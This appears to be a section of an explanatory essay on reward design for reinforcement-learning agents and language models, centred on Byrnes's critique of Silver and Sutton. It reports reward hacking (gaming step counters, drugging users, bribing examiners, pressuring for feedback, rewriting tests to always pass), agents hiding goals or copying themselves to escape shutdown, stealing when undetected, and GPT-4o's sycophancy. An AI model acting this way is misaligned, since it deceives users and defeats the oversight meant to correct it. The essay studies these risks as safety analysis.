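Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also expects powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning agents. But his *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die and cooperates only while it benefits from cooperating.

He first points out that a reward function is code, so "steps taken" has to mean something a computer can read, such as the count on a wearable tracker. An agent could raise that count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose each step earns 0.001 points. A user who walks 8,000 steps a day earns the agent 8 points, while a shaker that registers three steps per second all day earns it 259. If the user complains, the network can lower the weight on steps to zero, but then the agent gains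 nothing by getting the user to walk.

The other signals have similar problems. An agent could add hours of sleep by drugging the user, or raise a Spanish test score by bribing the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent can increase its reward by pressuring the user to give good feedback.

Byrnes therefore thinks a clever method of choosing weights wouldn't help. He imagines a system that picks coefficients for 100 real-world signals, and calls the range of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he expects every combination to encourage dangerous behavior. The experiments by Pan and colleagues give this some support on a small scale, since wrong measures caused harm more often than wrong weights did. But Byrnes argues from examples of exploits, which don't prove that every combination has a dangerous exploit. He also says he may be misreading the two-level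 proposal, since Silver and Sutton describe it only briefly.

Byrnes has a separate objection to correcting rewards by trial and error, which most reward designers already do and which he calls "the usual agent debugging loop." He expects it to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable agents, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction. Just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down could prepare by hiding what it is trying to do or by copying itself elsewhere.

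Readers of Byrnes's post disagreed about how well the loop would work. One suggested that developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway to make agents highly capable, and that this would also give them tools for making agents safe. Byrnes replied that he expected companies to fix dishonesty in early-2025 language models with the usual loop, but that he, Silver and Sutton were discussing later agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning. Another reader expected such fixes to work in every case developers test but fail in more extreme ones.

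We can't settle this question by studying agents in games and robotics. Randløv and Alstrøm could stop their bicycle agent from riding in circles by changing its reward because the agent couldn't anticipate or resist the change. In their paperclip example, Silver and Sutton assume that people will notice a problem and still be able to change the reward, while Byrnes assumes that a capable agent will prevent people from noticing the problem or from changing the reward.

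Silver has been cautious about how much the proposal solves. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked what a general agent's reward should be. Sutton called it "arbitrary" and gave the examples of winning for a chess player and perhaps nuts for a squirrel. He added that there should also be a reward for understanding the environment better. On this view, the theory of learning is the same whatever the reward is, so the theory doesn't help answer Byrnes's question of which reward to choose.

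### The reward and what the agent comes to want

Even a correct reward function might not produce an agent with the intended motives. Byrnes distinguishes the reward function, which scores what has happened, from the motivations the agent develops as it learns. An agent that plans ahead usually can't use the reward function to score a plan it hasn't tried. It relies on its value function, a learned prediction of future reward like the one AlphaStar used, and this prediction can be wrong about anything unfamiliar.

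Byrnes gives the example of an agent that earns a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The button works through a wire behind the wall, so the agent could also earn the reward by breaking the wall and shorting the wire. Suppose its value function rates getting the button pressed at 5 and shorting the wire at −2, though shorting the wire would actually bring a reward of 10. The agent leaves the wall alone because it chooses the action with the higher rating. If it shorted the wire once by accident and moved its rating halfway toward the reward it received, the rating would rise from −2 to 4. A second accident would raise it to 7, and the agent would then prefer shorting the wire to getting the button pressed.

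People show the same gap when they avoid addictive drugs. The drug would be rewarding, but someone who has never taken it can decide that taking it is a bad idea and refuse. Some addicted people take medicines that block the drug's effect, which Byrnes compares to an agent editing its own reward function. This is good for the person, but a programmer who relied on the reward function to control an agent would have reason to worry if the agent could edit it.

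One reader objected that the example is fragile, since a slightly smarter agent would see past the button to the wire and then to the reward itself. Byrnes answered that a person becomes addicted to a drug only by taking it, not by understanding how it works.

This distinction probably matters less for the agents in earlier sections. A simulated robot explores partly at random for years of simulated time, so it's likely to try many exploits by accident and learn their value. An agent that acts in the real world, where some actions can't be undone, would have to judge many plans without having tried them. A list of reward terms would then be a poor predictor of its behavior.

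### Are people evidence that a good reward exists?

Byrnes has called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He notes that reinforcement learning textbooks have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and hundreds of pages on how to maximize it. He doesn't have a reward function for a powerful agent, and says that nobody else does either. But he thinks one probably exists, because some people are both very capable and kind.

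Byrnes describes the human brain as a reinforcement learner with a multi-term reward. For example, eating when hungry adds to the reward, while pain and suffocation reduce it. Some terms are social, including a drive to be liked and admired. A prisoner who keeps a secret under torture loses on one term and gains on another, and whether the prisoner talks depends on how the terms balance. Byrnes suggests that programmers could in principle adjust the strength of each social drive in an AI, much as they now adjust the weight on motor torque.

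However, the social terms seem to work differently from any term in a walking robot's reward function. A torque penalty depends only on what the motors do. Byrnes thinks human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking, which is why many people would not enjoy being admired for someone else's work. He calls such rewards "non-behaviorist".

A reward function based on outward behavior can only penalize what it detects. Suppose an agent gains 10 points from a theft and loses 100 if the reward function detects it, which happens 5% of the time. The theft is then worth 10 − (0.05 × 100) = 5 points on average, so the agent learns to steal when it is unlikely to be caught. A larger penalty would deter this theft, but the agent would still gain from any theft it could hide well enough. A reward function that responded to the intention to steal would not have this gap, but nobody knows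 how to write one.

People are also imperfect evidence. The human reward doesn't reliably produce kindness. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives, but his own warning about powerful AI compares it to the Europeans who killed and enslaved Native Americans, and most of those Europeans presumably had normal social instincts. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain should count as a reinforcement learner. One reader of Byrnes's post also argued that people care about the real world mostly because evolution and culture shaped them to, not because of rewards during their own lives. If so, an AI given the human reward would lack much of what makes people care about the real world.

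### The case for ending hand-written rewards

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024), a workshop paper from Google DeepMind, starts from the same difficulty and argues that researchers should stop writing reward functions by hand. If every new task needs a new function, reinforcement learning won't work in the real world, because writing rewards will limit what agents can learn. The paper applies Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that build in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computation.

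Mathewson grants that reward design lies behind many of the field's successes, including the agents for Dota 2 and Gran Turismo. Even the reward for winning at Go required a choice, because human rule sets differ in rare cases and the designers needed one that lets a computer score any final position. In Gran Turismo, Sony's team found that an agent rewarded only for progress learned to follow a fast opponent around the track, making plenty of progress without risking a collision. The team added the bonus for overtaking after seeing this.

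The paper also predicts that rewards will keep coming from people. Hand-coding could still end, because people can instead rank recordings, demonstrate a task or describe a goal in words, and a learned model can turn those judgments into numbers. Evolution could in principle find rewards without such help, but Mathewson expects it to take a long time, and someone would still have to decide what counts as fit. One weakness of learned rewards is that people are often inconsistent and disagree with one another.

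### How developers reward language models

Language models are the most general agents available, and their training combines several of these approaches. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it starts with a model pretrained on a large body of text, trains it to imitate good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. It noted that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The reward is therefore still a weighted sum, but trained networks now compute many of the terms instead of formulas.

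The most common such network is a reward model. People rank several answers to the same question, and the network learns to predict the rankings so it can score new answers. Developers also write down principles. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company starts with a document called the Model Spec and teaches its models to apply it, using signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

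For some tasks, a program can check the result. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more while a proof checker tested its work. The checker determines whether a proof is valid, as the rules of Go determine who won, so nobody has to weigh partial signs of success. Other automated checks are easier to cheat. A program rewarded for passing tests can sometimes pass by replacing the tests with code that always reports success.

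Developers still write some terms by hand, even when they have an automatic checker. For its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek used one term for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between set markers. Early versions mixed languages in their reasoning, so DeepSeek added a term for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered the model's performance but made its reasoning easier to read. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, from the same month, had a term that favored short answers. Moonshot left it off at the start of training because it slowed learning. Hwangbo and colleagues phased in ANYmal's penalties for the same reason.

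Adding a reward term can upset the balance of the others, as it does for a robot. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its other reward models. This can happen, for example, if the other reward models prefer a candid answer while users are more likely to approve of a flattering one.

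| Answer | Other reward models | User ratings | Total with ratings weighted 0.25 | Total with ratings weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.025 | 1.7 |

The flattering answer wins once the weight on user ratings passes 0.5, even though the other reward models haven't changed.

Before the release, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in trials liked it, and OpenAI released the update. It withdrew the update after the complaints and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

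Silver and Sutton's proposal would also use satisfaction to adjust the reward, and this episode shows that satisfaction measured right after an answer can push a model in a direction that users come to dislike. But people noticed the problem and fixed it, which is how Silver and Sutton hope trial and error will work. GPT-4o did nothing to prevent the correction, so the episode doesn't test Byrnes's prediction about more capable agents.

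### What carries over from games and robots?

Requirements on how an agent acts carry over most clearly to more general agents. A robot that vibrates its legs can track its commanded speed almost perfectly, and a model that reasons in a jumble of languages can still reach the right answer. In both cases, the designers added a reward term for something they cared about that the measure of success missed. A general agent would face many more requirements of this kind, such as keeping a user's secrets or staying within a budget while it completes a task. Designers would still need to specify these requirements somewhere, even with more accurate measures of the outcome.

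Progress terms and event bonuses may carry over much less, because they mostly help agents that start out knowing nothing. In the ten-room game from the first section, an agent that chooses doors at random wins about once in a million attempts. But an agent that already picks the right door 90% of the time wins about 35% of its attempts (0.9¹⁰), so it can learn from the final reward alone. Pretraining can give a language model this kind of head start. Patel similarly told Sutton that imitation lets models get some answers right and that developers can then train them on experience.

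Sutton rejected shaped rewards as a way to build general agents. He thinks that systems built on human knowledge tend to lose to systems that learn from experience, and that a value function can supply the intermediate rewards. When a chess player captures a piece, the predicted chance of winning rises, and that increase serves as the reward for the move. The same process could in principle guide an agent toward a goal ten years away. However, a value function needs outcomes to learn from. Self-play gave OpenAI's Dota 2 agent a steady supply of outcomes when it learned from wins alone, but a company founder may see only one or two in a lifetime.

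Pretraining may also replace some of the reward terms that govern how an agent acts. Byrnes argues that a language model picks up human habits from text without needing a reward for them, and that this is a reason to take its apparent kindness partly at face value. Most walking robots start with no such habits, so their designers must penalize crossed feet and splayed legs. Escontrela and colleagues replaced such terms with a few seconds of recordings of a dog. The many reward terms used for earlier robots are therefore weak evidence that a pretrained agent would need as many.

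That protection could weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. In April 2025 Byrnes thought that language models got nearly all their abilities from pretraining, but he already saw a small and growing amount of ruthless behavior in models trained more heavily with rewards. Tencent's StarCraft II agent, TStarBot-X, is a modest parallel because it drifted away from human build orders during reinforcement learning.

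Success in games may also make reward design look easier than it is. A reader of Byrnes's post noted that AlphaZero and similar systems succeeded in settings where designers could easily make the environment impossible to cheat. A chess program, for example, can't change the rules. Designers of game-playing agents can also check their reward against the win rate, and robot designers can watch the robot, which is how the BIRD researchers discovered that humanoids with high scores were flailing. If a general agent gave medical advice whose effects took years to appear, or proposed a research plan that its users couldn't evaluate, its designers would have no quick way to find out that a weight was wrong.
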